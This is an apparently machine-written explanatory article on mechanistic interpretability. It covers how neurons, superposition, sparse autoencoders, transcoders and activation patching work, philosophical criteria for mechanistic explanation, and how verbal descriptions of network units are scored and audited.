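# Judging whether an explanation of a neural network unit is mechanistic

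## Units, activations and learned features

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the arithmetic inside a trained neural network to find out how the network turns its input into its output. The network receives a sentence or an image as a list of numbers, transforms the list through layers of simple operations, and produces another list, such as a score for every word that might come next. The constants in these operations, called weights, are set by training, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Because no person chose the weights, nobody knows beforehand how a given number in the middle of the calculation relates to the text or image. Much of the field's work therefore goes into explaining the network piece by piece, and the smallest piece is usually a single number.

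In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a unit "can be any scalar function of network inputs", which means that it yields one number for each input. That number is the unit's activation. The simplest example is a neuron, but a weighted mixture of neurons also counts, and so does a quantity that a separately trained model computes from the network's activations. A component that yields a list of numbers is not a unit, but each number in the list is. The definition does not require a unit to have any meaning.

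### A neuron worked by hand

A neuron computes

a = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b is another constant learned in training. The function f is nonlinear; a common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 2, 1 and 3, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1. The products are 1, −1 and 3, which sum to 3. Adding the bias gives 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the activation is 2. If the third input falls to 0, the sum is 0, adding the bias gives −1, and ReLU returns 0, so the neuron is inactive. An input with a positive weight pushes the activation up, and an input with a negative weight pushes it down. The field calls these effects excitation and inhibition, terms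 borrowed from neuroscience.

Upstream of the neuron means earlier in the calculation, and downstream means later. The neuron's three inputs are upstream, as is whatever produced them. In most layers, these inputs are themselves activations. A neuron in the next layer that takes a as an input multiplies it by its own weight, and a may enter thousands of later sums, each with a different weight.

An early and much studied case comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons that each become active on curved edges of one orientation. Each neuron receives input from simpler curve and line detectors, with positive weights from those of a similar orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. The curve neurons in turn feed into neurons for circles, spirals and other shapes.

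### Where neurons sit in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers, often thousands long) for each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added.

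The neurons are in the MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form:

MLP(h) = W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

This applies the single-neuron formula to many neurons at once. The vector h comes from the residual stream. Each row of the weight table W₁ is one neuron's w, the matching entry of b₁ is its b, and f acts on each neuron's sum separately. Each neuron multiplies its own column of W₂ by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Every later layer then receives the changed vector.

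Many recent models use a gated version, in which each neuron has two rows of input weights. These produce two sums, g and u, and the activation is a = f(g)·u (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*). The activation can be negative because u can be, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

Papers have used "neuron" sometimes for a coordinate of the activations inside the MLP and sometimes for a coordinate of the MLP's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundred times fewer parts when they counted activations inside the MLP than when they counted coordinates of its output. They suggest this is because f acts on the inner activations one at a time, which makes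 each a distinct step of the calculation. No comparable operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate would give entirely different coordinates but the same outputs.

In such spaces, the natural unit is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates. If the activations are (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the unit's value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

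### Why one neuron may answer to several things

Some neurons come close to tracking one recognisable property of the input, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle visual quality that the three share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text.

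The best-known explanation for why one unit responds to unrelated properties is that networks store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network stores two yes-or-no facts, f₁ and f₂ (each 1 if true and 0 if false), in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first fact is true, h is 1, and if only the second is true, h is −1. A later neuron that computes ReLU(h) recovers the first fact, and another that computes ReLU(−h) recovers the second. The scheme fails when both facts are true, because h is then 0, as it is when both are false. But if each is true independently on one input in a hundred, both are true on only one in ten thousand. Someone who recorded only h would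 see a unit that responds to two unrelated facts.

The same method works in more dimensions. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise overlaps of −½. When one feature is present at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way cause small false readings along each other's directions, called interference, which stays low as long as few features are present at the same time.

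Small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1, a full-scale network, where one layer has a neuron for cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

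For large language models, though, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Two features can have directions at right angles to each other, which requires no superposition, yet if those directions lie diagonally to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is about 0.8. If it fires for two features, two tokens remain equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is lower, at about 0.7.

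Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's highest activations can be about as easy to distinguish from those of other units as a learned feature's activations are. Over the broader range of activations, those of neurons are noticeably harder to distinguish than those of learned features.

### Learned features: the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Let x be a vector of activations from one place in the network. The SAE approximates it as

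x ≈ Σ z_j d_j + b

where each d_j is a fixed direction of length 1, each z_j is the activation of feature j on this input, and b is a constant vector. The collection of directions is the dictionary. It usually has many more entries than x has coordinates, but on any one input nearly all the z_j are zero. Bricken and colleagues, for example, studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

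The activations z_j come from an encoder, z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e), so each feature has input weights and a bias, just as a neuron does. But the encoder is not part of the original network. It runs separately, on activations x that the network has already produced.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

in which x̂ is the SAE's approximation. The first term is the squared reconstruction error (papers often convert it into explained variance, the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction captures). The second term charges for activity, at a rate λ that the researcher picks. A small case shows how the two pull against each other. Let x be (3.1, 3.9), let b be zero, let λ be 0.1, and let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two at strengths 3.1 and 3.9 rebuilds x exactly and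 costs 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Using only the third at strength 5 gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02 and an activity charge of 0.50, for a total of 0.52. The loss prefers one active feature and a slightly wrong answer. Directions must have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise shrink every z_j, lengthen every d_j to match, and escape the charge without becoming any sparser. Some newer designs drop the charge and simply keep the k largest activations on each input.

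An SAE takes in a vector and tries to return the same vector. A transcoder takes in what enters a layer and tries to return what leaves it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it for an MLP, with x now standing for the MLP's input:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec, with z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The transcoder's loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |z_j|, which has the same form as the SAE's loss but a different target. An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes that output as a sum of features, but not how the MLP produced it. A transcoder models the step from input to output. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines from the layer's input how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the layer's output. One can therefore run the network with the transcoder in place of the MLP, which gives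 a replacement model.

A learned feature can closely match a single neuron. In 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a distinct group of features whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single MLP neuron. These features are a minority of the dictionary, but they account for over half of all feature activations in the later layers.

### Circuits, and overwriting an activation

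Units work in combination. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, produces a given behaviour. It can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are units or larger components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections through which one node affects another. The car neuron in InceptionV1 belongs to a small circuit, in which it has positive weights from window features at the top of its patch of the image and from wheel features at the bottom. In a language model, the same neuron operates at every token position, and Arora and colleagues count each position as a separate node. A circuit can describe a whole task or a single prompt. Arora and colleagues needed at most a few hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement.

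Anyone with a copy of a network can also run it up to a chosen activation, replace that activation with a different number, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. Few other objects of study allow this kind of experiment. The new value may be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or the value it takes on some other input. Suppose the neuron worked out above, with activation 2, feeds a later neuron that gives it a weight of 2. The later neuron also receives a 1 from elsewhere with a weight of 1, and its bias is −1. Normally it computes 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. If the experimenter replaces the first activation with 0, the later neuron computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and passes 0 instead of 4 downstream. The weights and everything upstream of the replaced activation stay the same.

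The arithmetic is nearly the same for a direction. To raise its value by c, one scales the direction to length 1 and adds c times the result to the activation vector.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version that takes the replacement value from another run activation patching, and list several other names for it, including interchange intervention and causal tracing. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs. In the first, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, the model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but at one layer and one token position the experimenter replaces the activation the model computed with the saved Eiffel Tower activation. The experimenter then compares the third output with the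 other two. The replaced activation here is a whole vector, but the same procedure works for a single neuron. It also works for a single connection, where one later component receives the substituted value and all the others receive the original.

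## What a mechanistic account says that a prediction does not

Many explanations of neural network units describe only which inputs make a unit active. A typical one is a short phrase such as "mentions of legal documents", which researchers check by measuring how well it predicts the unit's activations. This is a predictive description. A mechanistic account explains how the unit's inputs and weights produce its activation, and what that activation then does in the rest of the network. A researcher who can read every weight and overwrite every activation can investigate both. Philosophers of science had already distinguished predictive descriptions from mechanistic accounts in astronomy and neuroscience, where the difference is easier to see.

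### Fitting a phenomenon and explaining it

Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles forecasts where the planets will appear in the night sky, and nobody now thinks that the circles explain why they move. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls such a model phenomenally adequate, which means that it turns inputs into outputs in nearly the same way as the system it models. Another of his examples is Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

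λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of 6,562 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is hydrogen's red line. Someone who has only the formula can calculate where the line falls without knowing why it is there.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley were in a similar position in 1952, when they published equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They derived the equations, which yield many electrical properties of neurons in other species, partly from laws of physics. Yet they insisted that they had not explained the pulse. Craver agrees, and thinks their work became an explanation only gradually, as later researchers discovered the details of the underlying mechanism.

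Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. At a synapse, for instance, one neuron releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and so change the voltage of the next neuron. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for a particular activity, and an arrow whose activity is unknown is a gap in the explanation. The paper covers only neurobiology and molecular biology and leaves open how far its analysis extends, but the analysis suits neural networks rather well. The entities are units, the activities are multiplications, sums and nonlinear functions, and every arrow is a known operation with a known weight. However, there are billions of arrows, so an explanation has to pick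 out the few that matter.

Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this idea into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. On their view, a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to identifiable parts and activities of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Some opponents of this requirement hold that mathematical models of neural systems can explain without referring to underlying mechanisms, as Ross recounts in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*.

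Craver defends the distinction on practical grounds, arguing that explanatory models are more useful for controlling things because we can use them to answer more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. For example, we can forecast rain from a falling barometer, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

He also warns that verbs such as "encode", "represent", "process" and "inhibit" can stand in for an activity without specifying it. This does no harm as long as everyone remembers that the activity is missing. In a neural network, "inhibits" is safe because one can replace it with "feeds in through a negative weight". "Encodes" has no such ready replacement. The claim that a unit encodes sentiment has the form of a mechanistic statement, but it leaves the activity unspecified until its proponent can name the operations involved.

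### A unit that seems to detect one property

Suppose a unit receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 if a text has a certain property and 0 if it does not. The unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). Someone records its activation on 1,000 texts and proposes the description "detects x₁".

| x₁ | x₂ | Number of texts | Actual activation | Activation if the unit detected x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
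| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 898 | 0 | 0 |

The description goes wrong on one text in a thousand. On 100 texts x₁ is present and the unit is active, on 899 x₁ is absent and the unit is inactive, on 1 x₁ is present but the unit is inactive, and the reverse never happens. The correlation between x₁ and the activation is therefore

(100 × 899 − 1 × 0) / √(101 × 899 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.994

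The description "Detects x₂" scores exactly the same. The two properties nearly always occur together in these texts, so the recordings almost perfectly support two incompatible descriptions, both of which are false.

Setting the inputs separately shows that "detects x₁" is wrong. On a text with both properties, the activation is 0.5. If the experimenter changes only x₂ to 0, the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the activation falls to 0, although "detects x₁" implies that it should not change. On a text with neither property, setting only x₁ or only x₂ to 1 has no effect, but setting both to 1 raises the activation to 0.5. The unit is active only if both properties are present, so it computes a conjunction. The same conclusion follows from the weights, since each property contributes 1 and the total has to exceed 1.5.

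The mistake matters more when the texts change. In a collection where all four combinations are equally common, the correlation between x₁ and the activation drops to about 0.58, and the explanation "detects x₁" is wrong on a quarter of the texts.

Correcting the description to "active when both properties are present" makes the prediction right for every possible input, but does not show how the network produces the activation. Consider a second network with two intermediate units, n₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁) and n₂ = ReLU(1 − x₂), each active when its property is missing, and a final unit that computes ReLU(0.5 − n₁ − n₂). The final activation is again 0.5 when both properties are present and 0 otherwise, so no record of texts and final activations could distinguish the two networks. But this final unit is on by default, and the absence of either property switches it off. On a text with only x₁,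 overwriting n₂ with 0 turns the final unit on, a test that cannot be run on the first network because it has no n₂.

### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

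A model-level explanation covers the network but not the software around it, which may pick the next token from the network's scores, call other programs or prompt the network repeatedly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this restriction as an accident of the field's history, and they accept that a correct account of the network may reveal little about a product in which several networks interact.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an explanation that fails this condition, in which a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. The steps are in order, but the aether does not exist. For units, this condition matters most with learned features. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder runs outside the network, so anyone who cites a feature needs some argument that the network contains a corresponding quantity.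 Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no direct test of this. They rely instead on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which a theory's success with new predictions would be miraculous if the theory were not roughly true. The conjunction example is a reason to apply that argument carefully, because "detects x₁" was very successful on texts of the usual kind.

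A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with three other kinds, each of which has a counterpart among explanations of units:

- A statistical explanation cites a correlation, as when someone forecasts ice cream sales from shark attacks. "Active on legal text" is of this kind.
- A telic explanation cites a purpose, such as the heart's being there to pump blood. "Helps the model draft contracts" is a telic explanation of a unit.
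- A nomological explanation cites a general law: a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do. "Responds to unrelated things because networks store more features than they have neurons" has this form.

All of these can be true and useful. To get from the law about metals to the mechanism, we have to add that heated atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod.

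The last condition, falsifiability, requires that some possible result would count against the explanation. "Detects x₁" meets this condition because setting x₂ to 0 refutes it. "Is involved in legal reasoning" barely does, since it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it.

These conditions lead Ayonrinde and Jaburi to a standard of fit they call explanatory faithfulness, also known as mechanistic faithfulness. It requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match. The two conjunction networks differ in their intermediate steps.

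### From recorded activations to a role

A finding can fall short of this standard by one or more steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out these steps by comparing research on networks with research on brains.

A network can contain information that it does not use. Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a layer's activations, and Barez and colleagues recount that such studies found many kinds of information in networks between 2016 and 2019. But a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task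 never required. Following criteria from Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define a representation as something the network uses. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must rely on that information, and planting it on an input where it does not belong must be able to mislead the network.

Intervening on a component can establish that the network uses it but still leave its role unclear. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately deteriorates. Permanent damage to the same region also impairs singing, but the bird later recovers. Hu and colleagues conclude that sudden silencing upsets the circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song does not isolate what the region itself does. A related problem arises in neural networks when someone ablates an attention head. Later components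 partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input, so the measured effect combines the head's contribution with the network's response to losing it. Hu and colleagues propose stating in advance what operation a component supposedly performs, then deriving which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

The roles of several components then have to fit together. In mice, a region in each half of the brain stays active while the animal waits to make a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown. Hu and colleagues describe their steps as recursive, not as a checklist. A result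 about organisation may show that the single neuron was the wrong thing to explain.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, address the same problem through the wording of claims. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observation, intervention and counterfactuals, and hold that evidence of one kind does not support a claim of the next. Their example is a model that refuses some requests. If activations in a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that one can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say so for the conditions tested, but not for new kinds of prompt. This result also does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, because other pathways might have the same effect. A counterfactual claim concerns one particular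 case, such as that a given change would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about a single activation seem easier to verify, since one can run the same prompt through the network with and without an edit to that activation. But the full difficulty remains when the claim is about a concept. For example, "If the model had not taken this for a chemistry exercise, it would have refused" does not specify which activations to change and which to hold fixed.

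A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers compared the kind of evidence with the kind of claim, and found that readers could take roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how the study classified verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use only out of habit. It is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings. In the study, verbal descriptions of features count as observational when their only support is a successful prediction on new text.

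### The case for prediction and for leaving things out

Oikarinen and colleagues set a different goal, which is for an explanation of a unit to approximate the function from input to activation in terms people can understand. They argue that "improving our understanding" is too vague to measure, whereas anyone can check whether an explanation picks out the inputs that make the unit active. They apply this goal only to explanations based on inputs, which they consider the majority, and not to explanations of a unit's effect on the output. This is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to use a unit to detect a certain kind of text needs to know only whether it is active on that text and inactive on everything else. On this view, "detects x₁" is a slightly inaccurate explanation, and "active when both properties are present" is a perfect one for both conjunction networks.

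Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the division between behavioural and mechanistic research "at best, misleading". They accept that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, but argue that behaviour helps researchers find mechanisms. It supplies the phenomena that need explaining, and researchers usually judge an intervention by its effect on behaviour. Unusual inputs and patterns of failure can also rule out hypotheses before anyone examines the network's internals. The conjunction example supports this. The one text with x₁ alone already refutes "detects x₁", and an investigator who looked for more such texts could have arrived at the conjunction by observation. So whether a method is called behavioural or mechanistic does not determine what it can support. The two kinds of claim still differ, because no collection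 of texts would have revealed n₁ and n₂.

Williams and colleagues also object to the search for a single true way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in one explanation and as the product of ion channels opening and closing in another. Williams and colleagues would choose the level of detail based on what the researcher wants to do.

The same goes for detail. A strict demand for a causal chain without gaps would probably disqualify almost every account of a unit in a large language model. But every account leaves things out, and most include some convenient falsehoods, as *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues) points out about models of the brain. Scientists who use an artificial network as a model of vision don't suppose that its layers have as many units as the brain region has neurons. Colaço and colleagues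 instead require accuracy about the features that the modeller does attribute to the system. Craver adds that a complete description would be useless to people because they could not keep track of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make the required precision depend on the purpose, so a guarantee about a safety-critical system calls for more of it than a rough attempt at steering.

An explanation is faulty when it omits something needed to answer the question. "Each property contributes 1 towards a threshold of 1.5" leaves out how earlier layers computed x₁ and x₂. That is acceptable if the question is only about this unit, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network detected x₁ in a text that lacks it.

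### Four claims about a unit

It therefore helps to know which question an explanation answers. Calling a unit "the x₁ unit" can be a claim about when the unit is active, how its inputs and weights make it active, whether the network uses it, or what role it plays. "Role" here means what Machamer and colleagues call function, which is the contribution a part's activity makes to the mechanism containing it. For example, the heart's pumping helps deliver oxygen.

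One example illustrates all four. Suppose the network's output is y = x₁ + x₂ − 4a, where a is the activation of the first conjunction unit. The output is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise.

| Claim | For the conjunction unit | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| When the unit is active | On texts with both properties | Activations recorded on many inputs |
| How its inputs and weights make it active | Each property adds 1 and the bias subtracts 1.5 | The weights, and the effect of setting each input separately |
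| Whether the network uses it | With both properties present, overwriting a with 0 changes y from 0 to 2 | The output after someone replaces the activation |
| What role it plays | It cancels x₁ + x₂ when both are present, so that y marks exactly one property | Specific predictions about which later quantities change, and in which direction |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the weight of −4 were 0, the first two would still be true, but the network would not use the unit. If the weight were +4, overwriting a with 0 would change y from 4 to 2 when both properties are present. The size of the effect is again 2, but the unit now adds to the sum that it previously cancelled, and a researcher who reported only the size could not distinguish the two cases. A mechanistic account has to establish the last three claims, and the first identifies the pattern of activity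 that the account must explain. The tests below follow the order of the claims, starting with the verbal description of when a unit is active.

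## Checking a verbal description against the unit's activations

A verbal description such as "mentions of legal documents" is a prediction that the unit will be active where the concept occurs and inactive elsewhere. To check it, a researcher chooses a dataset, labels where the concept occurs, records the unit's activations on the same inputs, and scores how well the labels and activations agree. Each of these choices can change the score a lot, even if the unit and the description stay the same.

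### Labels, activations and a score

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluation methods of 19 studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Nearly every method compares two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of the concept's label for that input, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent. The labels may come from an annotated dataset, human raters, a language model, or a generator that produces inputs on request. An input can be a whole text or image, or a single token or pixel. The dataset should exclude the examples used to write the description, because the description can fit those by accident.

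Some scores need a yes-or-no activation, so the researcher also picks a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Four scores matter most here:

- Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept.
- Precision is the share of the inputs containing the concept on which the unit is active.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that have both the concept and an active unit, divided by the number that have at least one of the two.
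- Pearson correlation needs no threshold. With aᵢ for the activation on input i, cᵢ for the label, and ā and c̄ for their averages, it is r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²).

The terms for these measures vary between papers and are easy to confuse. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction and the activation as the truth. Bricken and colleagues treat the unit as a detector and the concept as the truth, so they use "specificity" for the recall described above and "sensitivity" for the precision.

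Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a neuron that is active on pets. The dataset's six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. The table gives their scores for four descriptions and adds the correlation.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
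| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows a pet, and therefore an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. IoU and correlation are perfect only for "pet". Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that label is 1 on all six images. Adding images without animals, such as pictures of furniture, would make it defined.

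### Which scores drop when the description gets worse

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into tests of the scores. The missing-labels test deletes each of a unit's correct positive labels with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. Both changes make the description worse, so a usable score should fall. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units. It had to do so both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

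Of 18 scores, five passed: Pearson correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Recall failed the extra-labels test and precision failed the missing-labels test, as the pets example would suggest. Plain accuracy failed both. Two less common scores were borderline.

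Most of the failures involve units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000 and the labels match it perfectly. Deleting 5 of the 10 positive labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels are still correct for the 9,990 inputs on which the unit is inactive. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 and the correlation to about 0.71. Learned features are rarely active by design, so this situation is normal for them.

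Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1. Cosine similarity was a close second, but it depends heavily on the unit's average activation. Recall reached 0.67.

A score must at least pass both tests, but passing them cannot make up for a dataset that lacks the cases that would show a description is false. A false description of the conjunction unit reached a correlation of 0.994 because the dataset lacked such cases.

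### Simulation scoring and an audit of it

Checking descriptions by hand is slow, and a language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the work. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron based on texts that activated the neuron. A model then simulated the neuron by reading the description and predicting an activation for every token in a set of texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

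"Language models can explain neurons in language models" applied simulation scoring to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Simulation scoring then became a standard way to evaluate learned features too, and many later methods are variations on it.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly chose 300 neurons that had scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron is active where it should be. For the second, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether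 those tokens fit the description. They also checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 per cent valid.

On average, the neurons were active on about two thirds of the cases that their descriptions covered (precision 0.64), and about half of their activity fell outside the descriptions (recall 0.50). The average F1 was 0.56. For example, one neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions carried some information, since randomly assigned ones had an F1 of zero.

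Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range leaves little room for a correlation. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as active, whereas the simulation score is a Pearson correlation, which strong activations dominate. The result still matters to anyone who picks neurons because they scored above 0.8, since those neurons fall in the same range.

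Some descriptions are hard to check because their wording is vague. It isn't clear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, and over 30 per cent of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues had to decide which strings each description covered before they could count errors, and they suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. For English descriptions, it helps to write down how to label some borderline cases before looking at the activations.

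### Why top and random texts hide false positives

The simulation scores came from 10 texts per neuron, 5 with its strongest activations and 5 chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give an example of what such a sample misses. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000", and someone describes it as active on "2000 and 2001". The 5 top texts all contain "2000", so they agree with the description. The error can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a proportion p of the corpus does, the probability of drawing at least one such text is

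1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For p = 0.001 this is about 0.5 per cent, so the false description gets a perfect score in about 199 out of 200 samples. If the researcher instead writes sentences for everything the description covers, half of them contain "2001" and the precision is 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues' results agree with this. When they computed the Pearson correlation on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, adding false labels lowered it for only 60 per cent of real units, compared with over 99 per cent under uniform sampling. Concentrating on strong activations makes the correlation behave more like recall. The research group EleutherAI also regards simulation scoring as biased towards recall. It gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but is broadly described as activating on the word "stop".

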